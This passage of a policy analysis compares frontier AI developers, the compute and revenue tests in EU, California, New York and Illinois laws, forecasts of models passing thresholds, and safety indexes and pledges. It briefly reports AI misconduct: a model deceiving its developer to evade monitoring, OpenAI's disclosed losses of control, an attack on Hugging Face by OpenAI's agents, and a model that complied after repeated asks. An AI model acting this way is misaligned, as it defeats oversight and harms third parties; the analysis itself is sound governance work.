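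The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but that figure counts models, and the lead passes between companies less often. OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini in December 2024, and between June and October 2025 the lead passed from o3-pro to GPT-5 and then to GPT-5 Pro, all OpenAI models. On the same scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead that November, and OpenAI regained it within a month.

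Some changes in the lead are too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a new lead, even when the rise is within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. The table behind the turnover figures puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0, and each score could be off by several points. A result this close is not a good reason to shift scrutiny from one company to the other.

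### How far open-weight models lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. For each day, it took the leading open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times with random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch AI counted the open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's main score must be higher than the earlier leader's.

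The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind the open models are. The scores may understate it too, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so the comparison leaves those out.

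Other methods produce somewhat different estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each test a particular skill and nearly seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations to draw on.

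It isn't clear whether open models are falling further behind closed ones. Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on its tests the open models had gained ground. But in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. By October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

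### Companies that left, caught up or slipped back

Inflection shows how quickly a company can leave the frontier. It was founded in 2022, and the training compute for its Inflection-2 model reached 10^25 FLOP the following year. In March 2024, less than two weeks after Inflection released an improved version, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection survived as a company but stopped competing at the frontier. One of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman, went on to lead Microsoft AI, which makes the MAI models. An examiner who only removed Inflection from the list would have missed where its staff and knowledge went.

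Moonshot has moved closer to the frontier. In July 2025 its Kimi K2 scored 140 on the Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, released the next month, scored 150. A year later, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and second on a Vals AI index, according to Interconnects. Meta has also recovered from the poor reception of its Llama 4 models in 2025. By September 2026 it ranked third among developers on the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Meta could afford to start again after Llama 4, but a start-up might not have had that chance after one disappointing model.

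xAI's position is harder to judge. In spring 2026 some writers on AI safety argued that it was no longer a frontier developer, because Musk's eleven co-founders and many engineers had left and it hadn't produced a leading model for some time. Others estimated that it was about three months behind the leaders, rather than seven, and pointed to its good results on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles.

Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index support the sceptics. Grok 4.3 Beta, which xAI released in April 2026, scored 148.9. That was slightly below GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and about nine points below the leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with probably much less computing power behind it, came out three days later and scored 151.4. In November Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as a rival Anthropic model, IBTimes UK reported.

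But xAI still has more than half a million H100-equivalents and has carried out the largest known training run. It is still at the frontier under the one-year definition that Brundage and colleagues use. Good researchers with access to its data centres could probably close the gap with the leaders quickly, whether they worked for xAI or for someone renting the hardware. According to Epoch AI, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, already rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. That makes SpaceX important to the frontier even if Grok never leads again.

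### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Other companies besides SpaceX also supply their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Several of these suppliers make competing models, and some also own part of their customers. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google is another large shareholder.

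The money often returns to the investor. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Deals like this help a developer pay for its next model, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell how much of a cloud company's AI revenue would exist without its own investment, or how long the developer could continue if the investor withdrew.

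These ties make it difficult to count independent firms. The table of computing capacity above lists five developers. A count of chip owners would largely exclude OpenAI and Anthropic and add Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave. Both counts are valid. The developer decides how to train and test a model and when to release it, while the chip owner can refuse to supply the developer and may be the first outsider to notice an unusually large training run.

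A shareholding doesn't always give an investor control. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, although investors have put much more into the company since then. It makes sense to treat OpenAI and Anthropic as separate from their investors when judging their safety decisions, and to look also at their suppliers when asking who could stop a dangerous project. But a supplier that earns billions from a developer has a reason not to scrutinize it.

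### What a short lag means for watching only the leaders

If evaluators find a dangerous new capability in a closed model in January, a lag of four to seven months means a downloadable model would have it between May and August. AISI therefore treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. This is a good reason to examine the leading companies first, because their models are usually the earliest evidence of what other companies will soon be able to build.

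The leaders' safeguards don't spread in the same way. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but complied after being asked a few more times. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Improving the safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT would have done nothing to prevent that.

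Regulators and evaluators could use the lag to decide when to approach the companies that trail the leaders. Once a leading model shows a new dangerous capability, they have a few months to ask those companies how they will test for it and what result would make them withhold the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but doesn't yet cover open ones.

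## How laws decide which developers are covered

The White House framework is voluntary, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind frontier developers. All four laws start with a training compute threshold. The states' threshold is ten times the EU's, so a company can be regulated as a frontier developer in the EU but not in California.

### The European test

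The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. According to an explanatory recital in the Act, the total includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

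The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It considers evidence such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. This power matters most when a developer trains a strong model with little compute, and none of the American laws gives it to a regulator.

The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

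### The American tests

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model.

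A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. An investor with a minority stake would not normally be an affiliate, so a start-up could take billions from a cloud company without counting that company's revenue.

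Every frontier developer in California must report critical safety incidents and must not punish safety staff who raise serious concerns. When it releases a frontier model, it must also publish a short report, which can contain little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments at each release. It must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

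SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if it leads to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Many of the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI disclosed may therefore not have been reportable.

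New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version follows California's definitions, and the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) contains neither the cost test nor the distillation clause.

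From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company's main owners, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

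Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor can read unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, and must report on the developer's internal controls and compliance. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

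| Law | Test | Main duties | Key dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025; Commission can fine from August 2026; models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
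| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue with affiliates | All: release report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: safety framework, risk summaries, internal-use reports | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a disclosure statement and fees | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each |
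| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As in New York. Large: also a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each |

The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 averages about $1 million every ten minutes. Under the European formula, a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million.

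The main penalty clauses of the three state laws also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that failed to report a critical incident would break the law, but the state could not fine it under those clauses. An attorney general might try a more general statute, as Bonta has done against OpenAI with California's unfair competition law.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. That is plausible for the large American companies. But the standard could disappear quickly, because SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

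### Five companies under the four laws

**OpenAI** meets every test. GPT-4 had probably passed the European threshold by 2023, and OpenAI's revenue was in the billions of dollars in 2024. The company does not publish its training compute, but it could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours if it used all the chips Epoch AI estimates it had in December 2025 at 40% efficiency. At least one of its models has very likely exceeded the American threshold.

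Outsiders cannot tell which of OpenAI's models exceed the 10^26 threshold. The state laws cover a developer based on its largest model, but they require a release report only for models that are themselves above the threshold. OpenAI could therefore release a smaller model with a dangerous skill, and these laws would not require it to publish a risk assessment for that model.

**xAI** most clearly meets the compute threshold. Its Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and Grok 4 probably used about five times that threshold. xAI's own revenue is harder to establish, but this doesn't matter because the affiliate rule adds the revenue of SpaceX and the social network X. Without that rule, a rich group could avoid the heavier duties by keeping its AI developer in a subsidiary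 with few sales. The rule would also apply to a frontier developer owned by an oil or telecoms company.

**Mistral** probably meets the European test but not the American ones. Epoch AI's 2025 list put at least one Mistral model above 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large 3 uses about 41 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb its pre-training would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 41 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 400 trillion. Mistral has not published the number of tokens. A company of its size could train on 41 trillion tokens but almost certainly not on 400 trillion, so its revenue doesn't affect whether the American laws cover it.

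**DeepSeek** may fall outside all four laws. Epoch AI's estimate of V4-Pro's training compute is about a tenth of the American threshold, but so close to the European one that only DeepSeek knows whether it had to notify the Commission. If the true figure is below 10^25, the Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities or number of users. But it might have trouble enforcing the law, because DeepSeek's staff and assets are in China. Chinese rules apply to the company's public services there.

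*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by Crowell & Moring, claims that the state laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world. This is hard to accept because Mistral and DeepSeek both make models that many people would call frontier, but available estimates suggest that neither has used enough compute for the laws to apply. Making a model available to users in Illinois is not enough for a developer to be covered.

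New York's original clause on distillation might have covered DeepSeek. At the rental price assumed earlier for Nvidia chips, V4-Pro's training run would have cost about $13 million, well over the $5 million minimum. But the state would also have had to show that DeepSeek made the model by distilling another model large enough to qualify as a frontier model, and the public evidence of that is mainly a competitor's accusations.

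**Safe Superintelligence** is the best-known example of a company with a lot of money and no product. On the same assumptions about rent, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the $3 billion the company had raised by 2025 would pay for several. Starting such a run would make it a frontier developer under the state laws. It would then have to report critical incidents and respect the protections for safety staff, but it would not have to publish a release report until it released a model.

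Safe Superintelligence would also avoid the safety framework, the disclosure statement, the audit and the reports on internal use, because its revenue is below $500 million and it has no controlling parent whose revenue would count too. This is an odd result of the revenue test. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff poses mainly the risks of internal use, but it wouldn't have to report on those risks because it lacks the sales. The AI Act would not help much either, since most of its duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence knows how large its training runs have been.

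The lists that New York and Illinois will publish should settle some of these questions, because a company that files as a large frontier developer concedes that it has passed both tests. A company's absence will be harder to interpret, because the company may be below a threshold or may not have filed.

### How many models will pass the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass the fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. It takes the 10^25 FLOP threshold from the AI Act and the 10^26 FLOP threshold from a federal export-control framework. The US government has since withdrawn that framework, but the states also adopted 10^26.

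They start from the world's total AI compute, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed outside forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical growth of training compute (6.3-fold). They allocate 40% of the total to training in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Based on past years, they assume that the largest run uses between about 5% and 50% of the training compute, and they use a historical pattern to divide the compute among models of different sizes. In a typical year, models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute account for about 90% of training compute. They then draw models at random until the compute for each size runs out, repeat this 1,000 times, and count how many models pass each threshold.

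The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

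The last column is for a relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run. For example, a regulator might announce that for the next three months its rules will apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. Grok 4's training run is the largest known, so this threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, between the European and American thresholds.

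The table makes the difference look larger than it is, because it counts every model ever released for the fixed thresholds but only new models for the relative one. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, about 22 new models passed 10^25 in 2025 and 48 will pass it in 2028. A relative threshold would therefore cover about a third as many new models in 2028 as the 10^25 threshold, rather than a tenth.

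Epoch AI uses a different method to forecast the number of models above 10^26. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, the price of computing hardware and the length of training. It then projects how many notable models developers will release each year and how many will be close to that size, and estimates the sizes of the rest from the historical pattern. If current trends continue, about 30 models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and about 235 by 2030.

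Epoch AI also modeled two extreme scenarios. If investment stalls and the largest computing cluster costs about $30 billion, the number by 2030 is 61. If investors pay for a $1 trillion cluster and dozens of models are trained near the frontier each year, it is 528. These scenarios are informed guesses about the extremes, based partly on forecasts from 13 Epoch AI staff members.

The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close (24 and about 30 models), but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020–2023, and the true counts all fell inside its 90% ranges. This test offers limited support because they had fitted the model to data from the same years and some of the ranges were wide. The forecasts are probably good enough to show that a fixed threshold will cover many more models within a few years, but a regulator could not use them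 to decide how many staff to hire.

Both forecasts count models rather than companies. Epoch AI's June 2025 list averaged fewer than three models above 10^25 FLOP per developer. At that ratio, 165 models would come from about 60 developers, far more than are usually called frontier today. Kumar and Manning warn that their totals include models offered only outside the EU and leave out companies that may take on legal duties by modifying someone else's model.

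A relative threshold would keep the workload steady, but a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger one. Developers would also struggle to plan, because whether the rules applied to them would depend on the size of a rival's training run.

### The case for regulating companies instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) argues that the law should cover companies based on characteristics of the companies themselves. Its sample rule applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

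They argue first that training compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability. OpenAI's o1 gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from computing for longer when it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with well under 10^26 FLOP. Many small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large one. A threshold based on training compute will miss such systems, and changing the number doesn't solve the problem.

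They also argue that training compute is becoming hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or let a model continue to learn after release. Lawmakers have to decide how much of this compute counts. The laws already differ on synthetic data, which the European recital includes and the American statutes don't mention. A company near a threshold would have a reason to choose the most favourable counting method, and regulators would then spend their time checking calculations.

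Ball and Ramakrishnan consider tests of dangerous capabilities an even worse way, for now, to decide which developers to cover. Experts disagree about which capabilities matter and how to measure them. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them led to regulation.

Many risks don't come from a single model. A thief might steal the algorithm behind a model, an employee might sabotage the company's monitoring, or managers might quietly abolish a safety committee. Two models might be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies, but it requires separate approval for each drug because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

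Finally, they expect the list of leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the technology, which would make it easier for legislators to keep a spending trigger up to date. The rules could then require disclosures at regular intervals, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

This argument is strongest on what the law should require once it applies, since a rule about released models would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It is less convincing on which companies the law should cover. OpenAI would have escaped regulation only if o1-mini had been its largest model. A developer that makes excellent small models has usually trained a very large one too, and under the state laws one very large model is enough for the developer to be covered.

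Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine a compute trigger with company-wide duties as a possible intermediate step. The three state laws roughly do this. They identify large developers by compute and revenue, then require them to describe their internal governance, the security of their unreleased models and the risks of internal use.

### The defence of compute thresholds

Three months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, had defended compute thresholds in comments on a draft of Bommasani and colleagues' report for California. The comments, titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, represent their own views rather than the Institute's. They were not replying to the Carnegie paper, but they answer several of its arguments.

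They concede that a model can gain a lot from extra computation while answering, but argue that if two models get the same amount, the one with more training compute still tends to do better. Training compute therefore remains a useful sign of capability, though no longer the only one. This seems right as a general tendency, but it doesn't help with a small model that its developer runs for much longer than a rival's large one.

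Arnold and Bernardo are also less worried about definitions, because they argue that in most cases developers will be so far above or below a threshold that disputes about failed runs or synthetic data won't matter. The five companies above largely fit this argument. The method of counting makes no difference for OpenAI and xAI under either threshold, or for Mistral and DeepSeek under the American one. It could decide whether the European presumption applies to DeepSeek, and might also do so for Mistral Large 3.

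They think frontier risks come from the models rather than from the companies, which vary a great deal. This is their main disagreement with Ball and Ramakrishnan. A $1 billion spending trigger, for example, would cover OpenAI and almost certainly xAI, since renting the compute for Grok 4's final training run alone would have cost most of that. It would probably leave out Mistral and DeepSeek, as the American compute threshold does. A spending trigger misses a company that is efficient enough to build an equally dangerous model for less money.

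A spending trigger could work better than the state laws for Safe Superintelligence, because it doesn't depend on sales. But the company would have to spend a third of the $3 billion in one year before the $1 billion rule applied. A lower threshold, or a rule that covers any developer that meets either a compute test or a spending test, would be more likely to include it. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for both kinds of change.

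### Distillation, evasion and small firms

Distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's answers, is a problem for both approaches. The state laws count the compute used to train a model and to change it later, but they don't explicitly add the compute used to train the stronger model. A developer could therefore copy some abilities of a model above 10^26 FLOP and stay far below the threshold itself. It would also spend less on research, so an entity-based rule might not cover it either.

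Arnold and Bernardo suggest treating distilled models differently depending on the duty. If a company distils its own large model, one report could cover both models, since a second would be nearly identical and achieve little. But rules meant to prevent a particular danger may have to cover the distilled model too, because it can retain that danger. New York's original clause was a crude version of this idea, with a minimum cost that protected hobbyists and academics.

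All of these tests look difficult for the largest companies to evade. Arnold and Bernardo consider training compute hard to game because it still contributes so much to capability that a developer that cut it to avoid regulation would usually get a worse model. A company might try to avoid an entity-based rule by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few frontier developers. The affiliate rule in the state laws similarly combines the revenue of related companies.

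Developers have better opportunities for evasion near the thresholds. Under spending rules, they can dispute whether an engineer's salary or a data centre counts as AI research, and a company that designs its own chips can report lower costs than one that rents them. A developer just below 10^25 FLOP could postpone further training to stay under the threshold. These possibilities are not evidence that any developer has evaded the rules.

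Current American laws place little burden on small firms. A company must have paid for about $140 million of computing to be covered at all, and the expensive duties begin only at $500 million in revenue. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's large open-weight model also seems to be exempt, because California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. The European threshold corresponds to only about $14 million of computing at the same rental rate, and that price will fall as chips improve. The European threshold is therefore more likely to cover companies for which a team of compliance lawyers is a serious expense.

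Arnold and Bernardo would rather protect such companies directly than raise the threshold for everyone. A law can exempt small businesses, give them fewer duties, or release a model from its obligations after months of use without serious problems. They would also let lawmakers exempt open-weight developers, but only with a way to end the exemption if the risks grow. The weakness of this approach is that a small company may make a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, writing that smaller developers, or developers behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

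Ball and Ramakrishnan face the same difficulty. If models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons, a rule for the largest companies would not address most of the danger. They admit they have no very good answer, but they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They doubt that governments could restrict possession of such models without threatening personal liberty.

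Both papers predict that any threshold will become outdated, but some laws are easier to update than others. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature then decides whether to adopt them. The department must favour tests that are simple, that companies can apply to themselves before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can verify revenue for companies that publish accounts, but they mostly can't verify training compute or research spending unless the state also requires developers to disclose them.

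## Whom existing indexes, evaluations and pledges cover

Much of the scrutiny of frontier developers comes from outside these laws. Non-profits and universities publish comparisons of AI companies, evaluators test some of the models, and the companies sign voluntary pledges that outsiders can check. Most of this attention goes to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it published this fourth edition in July. It groups the indicators into six domains:

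- **Risk assessment** covers the tests a company ran on its current flagship model.
- **Current harms** covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** covers the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities.
- **Existential safety** covers plans and research for controlling much more advanced AI.
- **Governance and accountability** covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
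- **Information sharing** covers what the company publishes and which voluntary schemes it joins.

The institute chose the companies by starting with the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. It also considered companies that had led in the past and were still investing in frontier systems, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing. Mistral was the only newcomer; the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had covered the other eight. Arena can rank only models that the public can try, so this method would probably miss a company that kept its best model for its own staff.

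The institute's staff collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, for the first time since the first edition. The experts then graded the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

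| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
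| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, which explains OpenAI's C, although the accompanying text also gives the company a C+. The top three companies scored far above the rest, but some of the smaller differences mean very little. For example, a D- starts at 0.7, so xAI failed by 0.05. Raising its grade by one step in a single domain, such as from D to D+, would have added about 0.3 points in that domain and 0.05 overall, just enough for a D-.

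Answering the survey might have been enough to do that, because survey participation is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. Four others also measure whether a company joined something voluntary. One of them covers a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can reasonably reject that proposal and still test its models well. Nobody outside the panel can calculate how much these indicators affected the grades, since the experts did not use fixed weights.

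The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or simply doesn't publish them. It could not judge how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. It also expects that it understates current harm from AI systems because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, and that it may undervalue safety culture because this is hard to document.

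The index also examines some companies in much less depth than others. Its recommendations for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind concern particular policies and decision-makers, but it gives identical recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, even though Z.ai answered the survey and the other two didn't. Some reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. A low grade for one of these companies is therefore weaker evidence of bad practice than a low grade for Meta, about which the reviewers had much more information.

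The grades also don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence more than five weeks before it happened. OpenAI's joint-best grade for risk assessment is therefore out of date. In early December the institute still listed the summer edition on its home page.

### Other published assessments

The non-profit SaferAI looks only at safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%. The researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good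 the commitment was or whether the company kept it.

SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework. Cohere, a Canadian company that few people would place at the frontier, therefore has a public score of 8%, while DeepSeek has none. Under this rule, a company that cares about its reputation could avoid a bad score by publishing nothing. The Future of Life Institute instead marks companies down for having no framework, which gives them a reason to publish one.

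METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Eight of them are among the fifteen developers listed at the start: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The other four are Cohere, the American start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds at which the company would need stronger safeguards, and only eight gave conditions for halting development.

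Two other projects are useful for comparison, although both predate the 2026 index. AI Lab Watch, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates what seven companies do to prevent catastrophic risks and was last updated in September 2025. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. Its December 2025 edition covered thirteen companies, including IBM, Writer and the image-generation company Midjourney. That selection suits a study of transparency, but some of those companies are well outside the frontier.

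### Pledges in Seoul, Brussels and Washington

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined since. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty had published none by December 2025, including Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

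The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show it by other means. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta publicly refused to sign. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. European officials may therefore have a framework from Mistral that the public has never seen.

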